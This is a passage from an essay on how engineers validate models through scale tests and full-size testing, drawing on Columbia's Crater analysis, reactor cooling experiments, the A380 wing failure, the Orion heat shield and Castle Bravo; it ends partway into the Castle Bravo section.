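ASME's module describes the validation domain as a set of points, the conditions in which someone has compared the model with an experiment. NASA defines it as the region enclosing the inputs for which the results compare well, so it includes the gaps between the points, which can be large. If a wing were tested at low speed with its nose high and at high speed with its nose level, the ranges covered would include both high speed and a high nose, although nobody had tested them together. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for ten inputs would take 1,024 tests.

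Every validated model therefore involves some interpolation, and many uses go beyond the tested range. The risk of doing so depends on why the model works. Equations based on well-established physics are more likely to hold in new conditions than a curve fitted to old results. But even good equations can fail if something new happens, such as a material starting to crack.

Sandia National Laboratories distinguishes "traveling" uncertainties, which come with the model in every use, such as a flaw in its equations, from those that belong only to a particular experiment, such as an error in one laboratory's gauge. This helps an analyst work out which errors to carry over to a new use. But it assumes that those errors behave the same way in the new use as in the experiment, which is hard to know without taking a measurement under the new conditions.

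### Columbia and the Crater model

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the damage while the crew was in orbit. Over the following weekend, Boeing analysts estimated the foam's size and speed from film, and their estimates later proved remarkably accurate. To predict the damage they used a formula called Crater:

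*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 *d* ρ_P^0.27 (*V* − *V**)^(2/3) / (*S*_T^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6))

*p* is the depth of the hole, *L*, *d* and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface. *V** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S*_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The formula began in 1966 as a way to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it for the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside and checked it against tests with small pieces of ice and foam. They never tested large pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle.

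| Quantity | Range checked | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the range checked, but its volume was 400 times the upper limit. The formula predicts that a projectile ten times bigger in every dimension will dig a hole ten times as deep, if everything else stays the same. The small tests could not show whether this is true of foam.

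Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because it had overestimated damage in the small tests, so they regarded it as conservative. The point about the stronger layer had some merit. But the small tests used tiny projectiles, and nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the damage from one hundreds of times larger. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult the more experienced team in California.

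The part that broke was a reinforced carbon-carbon panel on the wing's leading edge, and Crater did not apply to it. For these panels the team had a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice less than an inch wide. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the team's 15 impact scenarios, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the team never fully explained its assumptions to the mission's managers.

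Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Evidence from the wreckage led the Columbia Accident Investigation Board to identify panel 8 as the most likely site of the breach. In July investigators fired a block of foam at 777 feet per second at a real panel 8, which had flown 27 times on the shuttle Atlantis. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reported that the foam punched a hole through the panel. According to Warwick's report for FlightGlobal, the damage surprised the testers. The flat side of the block hit the panel this time. In an earlier shot only a corner had hit, so the panel used in that test had only cracked. If the investigators had stopped after the earlier shot, they might have drawn the wrong conclusion from a full-size test.

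The same investigation found another case of extrapolation. NASA had certified the shuttle's bolt catchers, which trap fragments when the booster rockets separate, by extending an analysis of similar but not identical ones, and nobody had tested the hardware that flew. When the board had a few tested, they fell short of the required strength, according to the findings that Spaceflight Now published.

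### What NASA now asks for

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations partly in response to the Columbia findings. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024, and NASA (2026) has since produced a handbook for applying it. Analysts must record the validation domain of every model. If they use a model outside it, they must attach a warning to the results that lists the limit they exceeded, how far they exceeded it, and the possible consequences. When they report to decision-makers, they must also estimate the uncertainty, or state plainly that they have no estimate, and describe the qualifications of the people who did the work.

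For Columbia, this would have meant telling managers that the foam was 400 times larger than anything in the tests and that the analyst had used the program twice. The managers might still not have acted on it. The standard makes extrapolation visible but doesn't forbid it, and it sets no minimum accuracy. It binds only programmes that adopt it. It also lets analysts compare a model with either the real system or a more detailed simulation, so "validated" can mean that two simulations agree. Regulators who accept analysis in place of a test set further conditions.

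### The argument that no model can be validated

Oreskes and her co-authors think the word "validated" misleads people. They wrote about models of groundwater and rock, which governments were using to judge whether a nuclear waste site would be safe, and argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean showing that a model is true, which requires far more than the engineers' check on a computation.

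The argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, every relevant fact is given. A natural system is open, because there is always something the modeller doesn't know. Someone modelling groundwater needs to know how easily water moves through the rock at every point, but has measurements from only a few places, usually at a much smaller scale than the model's. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere would change the rock.

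Agreement with measurements cannot prove a model right, because a wrong model can also predict the measured value, perhaps because two of its errors cancel. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions make a model more probable, especially when they are numerous and varied. They call this confirmation and insist that it is always a matter of degree.

They also cite a review of five cases in which people later checked a groundwater model's forecast against what happened. None of the five forecasts was accurate, even though some of the models had matched past data well. Forecasts of this kind typically fail because the modellers misunderstood the system or because conditions such as the climate changed afterwards.

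Engineers reply that they never claimed to prove a model true. NASA defines validation in terms of the degree to which a model is accurate "from the perspective of the intended uses". On this view, calling a model "validated" is a limited claim, for example that it predicts the bending of one type of wing to within 10% under specified loads. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that even such a limited model rests on incomplete data, and that someone has to choose the tolerance. If a model can't meet the original tolerance, the people who need its results may be tempted to relax it.

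The logical argument seems to me too general to be much use on its own, because it applies to every claim about the world, including the claim that a wing which passed a test yesterday would pass it today.

It does establish that a label such as "validated" or "certified" doesn't show whether a model is right for a new question. Columbia's engineers, for example, were using a certified tool, Crater. The engineering definition of validation is more practical because it produces a numerical claim that the next test can contradict. Anyone applying it strictly would have rejected Crater for a piece of foam that size. But it leaves open who should set the tolerance.

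People disagree partly because they are modelling different things. A factory builds a wing to drawings from materials of known strength, and engineers can load it again if they doubt the result, whereas an aquifer is unique and mostly out of sight. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that writers in his field variously called validation essential, impossible, or able only to show that a model is wrong. Validation is hardest for a nuclear waste site, because the forecast has to cover thousands of years and all the measurements come from the first few decades.

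## Building scale models and converting their results

Engineers need measurements to check a simulation, but the full-size system may be too large or too dangerous to test in the conditions that matter most. For example, they won't cut a main coolant pipe on a commercial reactor to test its emergency cooling, but they can build a scale model and cut the pipe in that. The model's results don't apply directly to the full-size reactor, because different physical effects change with size at different rates.

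### Similarity, and why a model ship has too much friction

Two systems of the same shape behave alike if the dimensionless numbers that govern them are equal. A dimensionless number is a ratio, for example of two forces, in which the units cancel. For a ship's resistance, two of them matter, which Terziev et al. (2022), in *Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics*, define as

*Fn* = *V*/√(*gL*) and *Re* = *VL*/ν

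*V* is the ship's speed, *L* its length, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and ν the viscosity of the water. The Froude number, *Fn*, measures inertia relative to gravity and governs the waves the ship makes. The Reynolds number, *Re*, measures inertia relative to viscosity and governs friction.

An 8-metre model of a 200-metre ship has a scale of 1:25. If the ship travels at 10 metres per second, the model has the same Froude number at one fifth of that speed, 2 metres per second, because √25 = 5. But the model is then 25 times shorter and 5 times slower than the ship, so its Reynolds number is 125 times too low. Matching the Reynolds number instead would mean towing the model at 250 metres per second, about the cruising speed of an airliner. Terziev et al. (2019) point out in *A geosim analysis of ship resistance decomposition and scale effects* that engineers cannot scale down the physical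 properties of water along with the ship.

William Froude devised the earliest way round this in the 1870s. In the modern version, engineers tow the model at the correct Froude number, measure its total resistance, and subtract the friction they calculate for the model. What remains is the resistance from making waves, which they scale up to the ship. They then add the friction they calculate for the ship. ITTC's *Resistance tests*, a procedure from the International Towing Tank Conference, gives the friction coefficient as

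*C*_F = 0.075 / (log₁₀ *Re* − 2)²

Each coefficient is a resistance divided by ½ρ*SV*², where ρ is the density of the water and *S* the wetted area of the hull. Engineers multiply *C*_F by 1 + *k* to allow for the curved shape of the hull. If *k* is 0.15 and the measured total coefficient is 0.0040, the conversion looks like this:

| | Model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds number | 16 million | 2 billion |
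| Friction, (1 + *k*)*C*_F (calculated) | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Waves | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Total | 0.0040 (measured) | 0.0024 |

Applying the model's total coefficient directly to the ship would overestimate the ship's resistance by about 64%, before allowances for hull roughness and air. Raising *k* from 0.15 to 0.25 lowers the ship's predicted resistance by about 6% for the same measurement.

A scale model is therefore useful only with a theory of which numbers to match and how to correct for the rest. The theory for ships is good because naval architects have compared many models with the ships built from them. Columbia's engineers had no similar comparisons to check Crater's predictions for large pieces of foam.

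### Emergency cooling in a reactor

Most commercial reactors in the US are pressurized water reactors, in which water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. If a main pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water flashes into steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Emergency systems then have to get water into the core before the fuel's metal cladding overheats.

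This involves boiling, condensation, and water and steam moving in opposite directions through the same passages. Engineers study it with separate-effects tests, which isolate one phenomenon, and integral tests, which reproduce the whole cooling loop at reduced size so that the phenomena can interact.

*ECC Performance in the Semiscale Geometry* (Hanson, Cartmill and colleagues, 1974) describes both kinds of test at a federal test station in Idaho. In one separate-effects test, engineers built a reactor vessel out of plexiglass and pumped air and water through it to watch the flow in the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap through which water descends before it rises into the core. Air is easier to handle than steam but doesn't condense, so they repeated the test with steam and found that condensation and evaporation strongly affected how much water got down. The integral tests used a vessel with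 a pump, a steam generator and pipes that the engineers could rupture.

### Semiscale

The Idaho test rig, called Semiscale, used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, reports that in tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure in the pipes unexpectedly kept all of the emergency water out of the core after certain simulated accidents.

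The experimenters first suspected that the nitrogen used to drive the emergency water out of its tank was also pushing the water out of the vessel. In two of the earlier tests, water had collected at the bottom of the vessel, then shot out of the break as soon as the injection ended and the gas could follow it in. *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) describes three further tests. The engineers shut off most of the gas in one and all of it in another, and ran the third without emergency water for comparison.

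In the test with a little gas, injection began nine seconds after the rupture and delivered about 72 kilograms of water over the next 29 seconds. Steam flowing backwards through the core still swept most of the early water out through the break. Once the steam slowed, water began to collect in the bottom of the vessel, but there were never more than about 34 kilograms, too little to reach the core. The rising water then blocked the steam's way out. Pressure built up until the steam pushed the water down and escaped, and this repeated about twice a second until nearly all the water had gone. The heater rods reached much the same temperatures with and without emergency cooling.

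Olson says that the differences between Semiscale and a real reactor "make invalid any direct extrapolation", so the Semiscale results do not establish that a real reactor's emergency cooling would fail. The heated part of Semiscale's core was only 23 centimetres long. He also says that its components were intended only to produce physical processes similar to those in a reactor, not to be scale models of reactor parts.

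Hanson and colleagues later measured one of the distortions. A vessel's wall area grows with the square of its size and its volume with the cube, so a small vessel has more wall per litre of water. Semiscale's downcomer had about ten times as much wall per litre as a reactor's. Its hot walls boiled the incoming water, and the steam held back the water that followed for much longer than it would in a reactor. The result also depended on how the pipes were arranged. In a later version of the rig, the engineers injected water at the bottom of the vessel, and it stayed there.

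### The dispute over the results

Semiscale scientists travelled to Washington to explain their findings, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, the people they met were reluctant to believe that the results applied to large reactors. The sceptics had good technical grounds, since the experimenters themselves had warned against extrapolation. But if the rig was too unlike a reactor for a failure of emergency cooling to count as evidence, a success would not have counted either, and nobody had a better test to cite.

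The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated US reactors, responded with Interim Acceptance Criteria, a more conservative set of licensing requirements. It put them into effect at once, without the usual comment period. This seems a reasonable way to treat a result that shows a danger but can't be converted into a number for the full-size plant.

Hearings on emergency reactor cooling ran from 1971 to 1973. Finlayson's independent review at the California Institute of Technology, *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness*, calls them lengthy, controversial and technically complex. One critic of the Atomic Energy Commission was Ford, a young economist. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) says he had been running a pilot study at Harvard on the costs and benefits of different ways to generate electricity. On the other side, Leeper (1973) argued in *How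 safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?* that simulations verified by a variety of tests gave assurance that the systems would work. His argument depended on the tests resembling a reactor closely enough for their results to apply to one.

### LOFT, a small reactor built for accidents

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho, was much larger and had a working nuclear core. Milton Shaw, the AEC official in charge, had redirected the project towards checking the computer codes that regulators would use to judge emergency cooling designs. This required more instruments and stricter quality standards, and some suppliers refused to bid. The first accident test with nuclear heat took place on 9 December 1978, years after the hearings ended.

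*Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) describes a test that represented a complete break in one of the four inlet pipes of a commercial reactor. The core was producing 25 megawatts, less than 1% of the heat of a large plant. Emergency water refilled the bottom of the vessel within 35 seconds and the core within 55.

The code predicted the first rise in cladding temperature, but not that water would then sweep through the entire core and cool the cladding again by about eight seconds, before any emergency water arrived. The cladding peaked at 516°C, lower than predicted. In a second test in May 1979, at 37 megawatts, it reached 641°C and then cooled the same way.

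The flow at the break caused this. For the first few seconds, cool water poured out of the broken pipe. When hotter water from the core reached the break, it began to boil, and the outflow dropped abruptly. The pumps were still running, so more water entered the vessel than left it, and the surplus went down the downcomer and up through the core.

The analysts considered other explanations, including that the thermometers had cooled but the fuel had not. They then cut the calculated flow through the break by 15% and changed the point at which the code treated the water there as boiling. The adjusted model reproduced the cooling in the first test. When they used it to predict the second test, it came closer to the peak temperature but missed the cooling again. They had fitted the model to one result without getting all of the physics right.

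The real fuel stayed cooler than the code predicted, so the error was at least on the safe side. Leach and Linebarger, of the contractor EG&G Idaho, then used the model that had reproduced the first test to simulate a large commercial plant. They found excellent agreement with the LOFT measurements and concluded that LOFT was correctly scaled and that such an accident would be much less severe than people had thought. I find this only partly convincing. Nobody had broken a pipe at the large plant, so they were comparing measurements from a small reactor with a calculation for a big one, and the model they used had just failed to predict the second test. The early cooling also depended on the pumps. In a harsher test in June 1982, the flow through the core stagnated and the fuel heated up more, though no fuel rods ruptured.

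After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the LOFT team turned to small leaks. For a test that May, they left the data unprocessed for three weeks while analysts finished their calculations, except for some early readings needed to describe the valve. The codes calculated the pressure well while steam was escaping, but none was accurate once water or a steam-water mixture was passing through the valve. The test also showed that the gauge on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, read higher than the true water level. That matters to operators who use the gauge to judge how much water is left in the reactor.

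### APEX and the passive reactors

Westinghouse's AP600 and its larger successor, the AP1000, depend much less on pumps in an emergency. Valves release the pressure in stages until gravity can drain water from a tank into the reactor. The driving forces are weak, so a modest resistance in a pipe or a little trapped steam could delay the water.

Oregon State University built the Advanced Plant Experiment (APEX) to test this, at one quarter of the AP600's height and 1/192 of its volume. According to *APEX Test Facility Description*, it had 48 electric heater rods totaling 600 kilowatts and could run at up to 2.76 megapascals, about a fifth of a large reactor's normal pressure. A data system continuously recorded about 750 channels, including temperatures, pressures, liquid levels, water and steam flow, and the weight of water in the large tanks.

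Events in APEX happen twice as fast as in the plant, because APEX is one-quarter of the plant's height and the time water takes to fall under gravity is proportional to the square root of the height. The same rule sets the speed of a model ship. An operator of the real plant would therefore have two minutes for something that takes one minute in the model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviewed both designs, drew on about 75 APEX tests for the AP600. For the AP1000, Oregon State raised the heating power to 1,000 kilowatts and enlarged several tanks and pipes. NRC's *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* (2005) reports eight further tests, in which two or more safety features failed at once. The core stayed cool in most of them but heated up in two. When two of the four final pressure-release valves failed on the side of the plant without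 the pressurizer, the water level fell below the top of the core in some simulated breaks. Failures on that side also delayed the gravity-fed water more than failures on the other side did.

The tests confirmed that steam leaving through the final valves carried a lot of water. A code that underestimated this effect would overestimate the water left in the core, so the NRC says that codes for the AP1000 must predict it adequately or err on the safe side. The NRC certified the design in 2006, according to Oregon State University. The APEX results were part of the case for certification, along with Westinghouse's calculations, as US licensing rules for new reactor designs allow.

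### Ranking the distortions

No model of a reactor can match every dimensionless number, so designers must decide which mismatches to accept. *Scaling analysis for the OSU AP600 test facility (APEX)* describes APEX as the first integral facility designed with Zuber's Hierarchical Two-Tiered Scaling. In this method, engineers first analyse the whole system to find which processes matter in each phase of an accident, then examine those processes in detail.

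Designers of a scale model compare processes by speed. Suppose water passes through a reactor's downcomer in 10 seconds, and heat from the walls would take 200 seconds to boil it. The ratio of the two times is 10/200 = 0.05, so wall heating hardly matters. In a model with the same transit time but ten times as much wall per litre of water, the ratio is 0.5, and wall heating can change the outcome. The designers might insulate the walls or correct for the effect in the analysis. They can tolerate a large error in a process whose ratio is tiny in both the plant and the model.

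For APEX, the NRC's analysis found that the largest distortion in how the system loses pressure was a factor of two, because water and steam have different properties at the model's lower pressure. APEX was most faithful in the final phase, when the real plant is also at low pressure. A larger distortion is that steam carries water away four to six times too readily in APEX when the water level is below about the middle of the space above the core. This error makes the test harsher than the real accident, so if the core stays covered in APEX, this effect should not uncover it in the plant. But a code tuned to match APEX at those water levels would be wrong for the AP1000.

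Building test facilities at several scales gives some protection against unnoticed distortions. Engineers also tested the AP600's cooling in two larger-scale facilities, ROSA-AP600 and SPES, and the NRC says that every phenomenon seen in them also appeared in APEX. If a computer code predicts the behavior of small and large models equally well without retuning, that is evidence it will work at full size. If its error grows with size, the full-size prediction is suspect. The same reasoning applies when AI developers use small models to predict how a large one will perform.

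Mascari (2024), in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications*, reports that reactor codes have done fairly well by this standard, and that their accuracy "may not depend upon the scale" of the experiment. The cautious "may" is justified because all of these facilities are much smaller than the plant, and several may share a distortion, such as electric heaters that don't behave quite like nuclear fuel.

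### What scale models find and what they miss

Scale models can reveal processes that analysts left out of their equations or represented badly. Semiscale's expelled water and LOFT's early cooling both surprised people who had good codes. Analysts can run a simulation at full size, with no conversion, but often have few full-size measurements to check it against. Each method can make up for part of the other's weakness, so reactor engineers use scale models mainly to test codes and then use the codes to predict the plant.

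Scale models are less reliable for strength. The stress caused by a structure's own weight is proportional to its height, so a 1:25 model made of the same material carries only 1/25 of that stress. Brittle materials also break at their worst flaw, and a larger piece is likely to contain a worse one. In the standard weakest-link theory, strength is proportional to volume^(−1/*m*), where *m* is higher for materials whose strength varies less. A 1:25 model has 1/15,625 of the volume, so with *m* = 10, a plausible value for a ceramic, it would withstand about 2.6 times as much stress as the full-size part. Testing only the model would therefore greatly overestimate the strength of the real structure.

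A small model also doesn't reproduce how the full-size system is made. A wind tunnel model usually copies only the outer shape of an aircraft, so it could not have exposed the fault in the 787's wing join. Even a structural model has fewer or simpler joints, and a skilled technician may make it in one piece where the factory bonds or welds many pieces together. Thick composite parts are a particular concern because wrinkles and gaps can develop as layers build up. Engineers can find these defects only in parts made at full thickness by the process the factory will use. The Titan submersible had a thick composite hull, and its builder also tested scale models.

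## Testing the full-size system with instruments

Engineers have to test a full-size structure, built the way the factory will build it, to find out how size and manufacturing methods affect it. The most informative tests destroy the specimen, so a manufacturer often gets only one chance. How much it learns depends heavily on what the analysts predicted and where the engineers put the sensors before the test.

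### How a good test proceeds

The analysts commit to their predictions before the test. For a wing, a complete prediction gives the expected strain at every gauge and load level, and the load and place at which the wing will break. The team also agrees beforehand how large a gap between prediction and measurement will stop the test, because it is hard to decide this impartially when the test is nearly finished and there is a schedule to keep.

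Engineers then place some gauges where the model predicts the highest strains. Because the model may be wrong, they put others at joints, cut-outs and changes of thickness, where models are least reliable. They put a few on plain stretches of structure, where they can calculate the strain by hand, to check that the rig is applying the right load. On thin panels they often fix gauges in pairs, one on each face. The two readings agree while the load only squeezes the panel. If the panel starts to buckle, one face is compressed more than the other, and the readings separate before anyone can see a bulge.

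Instruments also have to cover the right range. The 2022 launch of Artemis I, the uncrewed first flight of NASA's new Moon rocket with its Orion capsule, did more than $26 million of damage to the launch tower and pad, about five times what NASA had set aside for repairs. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), earlier acoustic tests had concentrated on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20 hertz. For low frequencies, NASA relied mainly on data from the Space Shuttle. During the launch, vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz opened the doors of electrical cabinets on the tower and let in corrosive exhaust.

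Loading proceeds in steps, with a pause at each one to compare the readings with the prediction. Suppose the model predicts the same strain at two gauges, in millionths (the numbers are invented):

| Load (% of limit load) | Predicted | Gauge A | Gauge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 624 | 602 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 1,248 | 1,205 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 1,872 | 1,810 |
| 80 | 2,400 | 2,496 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3,120 | 3,550 |

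Gauge A reads 4% above the prediction at every step. A constant proportion suggests a simple cause, such as metal slightly less stiff than the analysts assumed. Gauge B matches the prediction almost perfectly up to 60% load, then reads 8% high at 80% and 18% high at full load. Something changed in the structure between 60% and 80%, perhaps a panel buckling or a joint slipping, and the engineers should stop at 80% to find out what. If they had gone straight to full load, they would have seen the 18% error but not the load at which it began.

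Under European and US rules, the structure must not bend permanently in any harmful way at limit load, so engineers unload it and check that the gauges return to zero. At ultimate load (150% of limit load), it may bend permanently but must hold for at least three seconds. The extra 50% allows for weak material, imperfect manufacture, calculation errors and higher loads than expected. Most flights never come near limit load, but news reports often equate it with normal operation. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006), for example, describes the target as 1.5 times the stress of normal operations.

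*Static testing of a A400M complete structure*, about a military transport aircraft, describes the same order, with testers working up to limit load before continuing to ultimate load. Some manufacturers then keep going until the structure breaks. A wing that holds at 150% of limit load is at least that strong, but only breaking it shows its actual strength and its weakest point. Because this destroys the wing, engineers do it after the other load cases.

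Afterwards, the analysts look for a physical reason for each disagreement and correct the model. They should then check the corrected model against readings from gauges they left out of the correction and, if possible, against a new test, as the LOFT analysts did.

### The A380 wing

In February 2006, a wing of the A380, Airbus's new double-deck airliner, ruptured during a test in France. The wing had already carried limit load, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), and engineers were working towards ultimate load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* puts the failure at 145% of limit load, 3.3% short of the target, after the wing had deflected by more than 24 feet (7.3 metres). It broke between the mountings of the inner and outer engines. ATW's *Other News* (2006) reports that the load was being raised from 145% to 150% at the time.

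Another A380 was due to fly at the Singapore air show the following week, and AIN assured visitors that they were in no danger. The assurance was reasonable because the broken wing had carried 45% more than the worst load expected in service.

The 3.3% is the wing's shortfall from the requirement, which equals the model's error only if the analysts expected the wing to break at exactly 150%. If they had designed in a small margin and expected 155%, the error was 6.5%. That would still be a good prediction of when such a large, complicated structure will break, so people who favour simulation can cite the result as support.

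People who favour testing stress that the wing failed after the calculation had predicted it would hold. Running the same model again would not have revealed the problem, and neither would a test that stopped at 140%. The wing would have passed that test, and the readings might have looked quite normal.

Random variation between wings complicates both arguments. Suppose the strength of wings built to the same design varies with a standard deviation of 3%. If the average wing could carry 150% of limit load, about one in eight would still break at 145% or below. If the average were only 145%, about one in eight would reach 150% and pass. Testing a single wing therefore can't reliably distinguish a design that just meets the requirement from one that just misses it, though it can show that the design is far from breaking at limit load.

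Airbus said the wing needed "refinements" but no redesign, according to AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal*. Engineers from Airbus, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration were to review the failure. By March, Noël Forgeard of Airbus's parent company was insisting that the wing would not need another test, according to vpcaptain (2006), who paraphrases Flight International in the pilots' forum discussion *A380 Broken Wings*. The regulators certified the A380 that December, accepting an analysis of the strengthened wing that used test results from the broken one.

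Grunf, in the forum thread *A380 wing comes off* (2006), thought it questionable for Airbus to defend its finite element model and also calibrate it with the failed test, since "one can always do this with bad results". The objection is generally sound, but the analysts knew where the wing had broken and at what load, and had to show only that a reinforced version would carry about 3.4% more in the same load case. That extrapolation was far smaller than the one Columbia's engineers made with Crater. If the A380's wing had broken at 110%, analysis alone would have been a poor basis for approving the repair.

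Some risk remained in the parts that had not broken. The test had shown that they could carry 145%, but not that they could carry 150%. Stiffening one part of a wing also makes that part carry more of the load and can change the strains around it. The broken specimen was the first completed set of wings. Later wings had the reinforcement and came from workers with more practice and perhaps different habits. A static test also uses a new structure in a hangar, so it provides little evidence about a wing that has flown for 20 years through heat, cold and damp.

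### Orion's heat shield

A flight test exposes the system to conditions that no ground rig can fully reproduce. Orion returns from the Moon at nearly 25,000 miles an hour, and its heat shield reaches almost 5,000°F (about 2,800°C). The shield's outer layer is made of Avcoat, which gradually chars and wears away, carrying heat with it.

NASA tested samples of the Orion capsule's thermal protection materials in arc jets, which blow extremely hot gas over them at high speed. *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion’s Heat Shield Ready*, which NASA published just before Artemis I came home, reports more than 1,000 tests of these materials and says an engineer was confident in the result. Certifying the heat shield was still a main purpose of the flight. The NASA Office of Inspector General notes that ground tests can't reproduce the exact combination of temperature and speed of reentry.

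The capsule landed safely on 11 December 2022, with the cabin at a comfortable temperature, so anyone who judged the test only by the capsule's survival would have passed the heat shield. When engineers inspected the shield, they found more than 100 places where the charred layer had cracked and broken off in pieces instead of wearing away as predicted. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that a repeat could lead to the loss of the vehicle or its crew. No debris seemed to have hit the capsule, but the fragments were large and numerous enough that they could have disabled a parachute.

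The flight also exposed an error in the thermal model engineers had used for the four bolts that join the capsule to the module behind it. Three of the bolts had eroded more than expected. With the correct information, the model predicted more melting than the design allowed.

NASA traced the cracks in the shield to trapped gas. Orion made a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then re-enters. Between the two dips, the outside heating fell, but heat already stored in the Avcoat kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable, so the gas built up pressure and cracked the charred layer.

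The ground tests had missed this because they were too severe. Strong heating quickly turns Avcoat into a porous char that lets the gas out. The real flight heated it more gently, so char formed slowly while gas continued to build up. When the same cause drives two competing processes, the worst case can lie in the middle of the range, so a harsh test may not cover milder conditions. Engineers often assume that it does, which is reasonable for a wing bent in one direction.

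Instruments and samples helped investigators find the cause. The shield carried pressure sensors, strain gauges and thermometers at several depths, which showed when pieces had come off. Engineers also cut about 200 samples from the shield. Before the flight they had identified some permeable areas of Avcoat, and these had not cracked. Since the permeable and non-permeable Avcoat had gone through the same entry on the same shield, this was strong evidence that permeability made the difference. After improving an arc jet to match the heating in flight more closely, engineers reproduced the cracking on the ground. They also tested a block with permeable and non-permeable parts side by side. The investigation included 121 heating tests.

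NASA may have relied too much on experience with a different product. Workers used to make Avcoat shields by filling honeycomb cells by hand, whereas Orion's shield uses preformed blocks. The material kept its name, but a change in manufacturing can alter a property that nobody thought to specify. According to The Space Review, a NASA official called permeability "essential" but said this became clear only when engineers examined parts of the shield.

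### Flying a crew with the same kind of shield

The Orion capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon, had a nearly identical shield. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the flight path so that Orion would fly a shorter distance between entering the atmosphere and splashing down. Live Science's *There's an issue with the Artemis II heat shield* explains that the capsule would come in more steeply and make only a small "loft" instead of a full skip, so it would spend less time in the conditions that had trapped gas on Artemis I.

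The case for flying a crew therefore depended on NASA having found the right cause. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed the evidence for three months and agreed with NASA about the cause. That agreement did not show that the new path was safe. In May 2024, before the investigation had finished, the NASA Office of Inspector General had warned that a different path might make the char loss worse or cause new problems. Replacing the shield also had risks, because it would have relied on a new manufacturing process that NASA had not finished qualifying.

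Former astronauts disagreed about the decision. Danny Olivas, who served on the independent team, called Orion's "a deviant heat shield" but believed that NASA understood the problem (Wattles, 2026, *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw*). Charlie Camarda, a heat shield specialist, called the plan crazy. Another critic, Pope, complained in Scientific American that NASA had neither changed the material nor flown it again without a crew, though he thought the mission would probably end well. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, defended the analysis but told an interviewer that this was not the right way to do things in the long term.

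Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost much less char than on Artemis I, consistent with arc jet tests since that flight. A later NASA review counted nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and found the shield's performance in line with predictions.

The safe landing does little to settle the argument. Suppose a critic had put the chance of disaster at 10% and NASA had put it at 0.1%. The critic would have given a safe return a 90% chance and NASA a 99.9% chance, so one safe return favours NASA's estimate over the critic's by a factor of only 1.11.

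The fall from 103 spots to nine is much better evidence. Such a large drop would be unexpected if trapped gas had not been the cause, or if the new path had not reduced it. The agreement with predictions is harder to judge because NASA does not give the number of spots it predicted. Engineers have scanned the shield with lasers to measure how much material wore away, and will compare the result with the analysis. That comparison could reveal errors that a count of damaged spots would miss.

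The flight supports using this shield on this kind of entry. It gives much less support for longer skips, and NASA has not relied on it for them. NASA has also changed the shield for Artemis III, making the blocks more uniformly permeable, so part of the evidence from Artemis II applies to a design that is already being replaced.

### Castle Bravo

Artemis I had no crew, so the error in the predictions hurt nobody. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons of TNT, with a possible range of 4 to 8, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. The predicted yield varies slightly between accounts, but the actual yield is 15 megatons in all of them.

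The error came from the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says that 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another form of hydrogen, which then fuses with the deuterium:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

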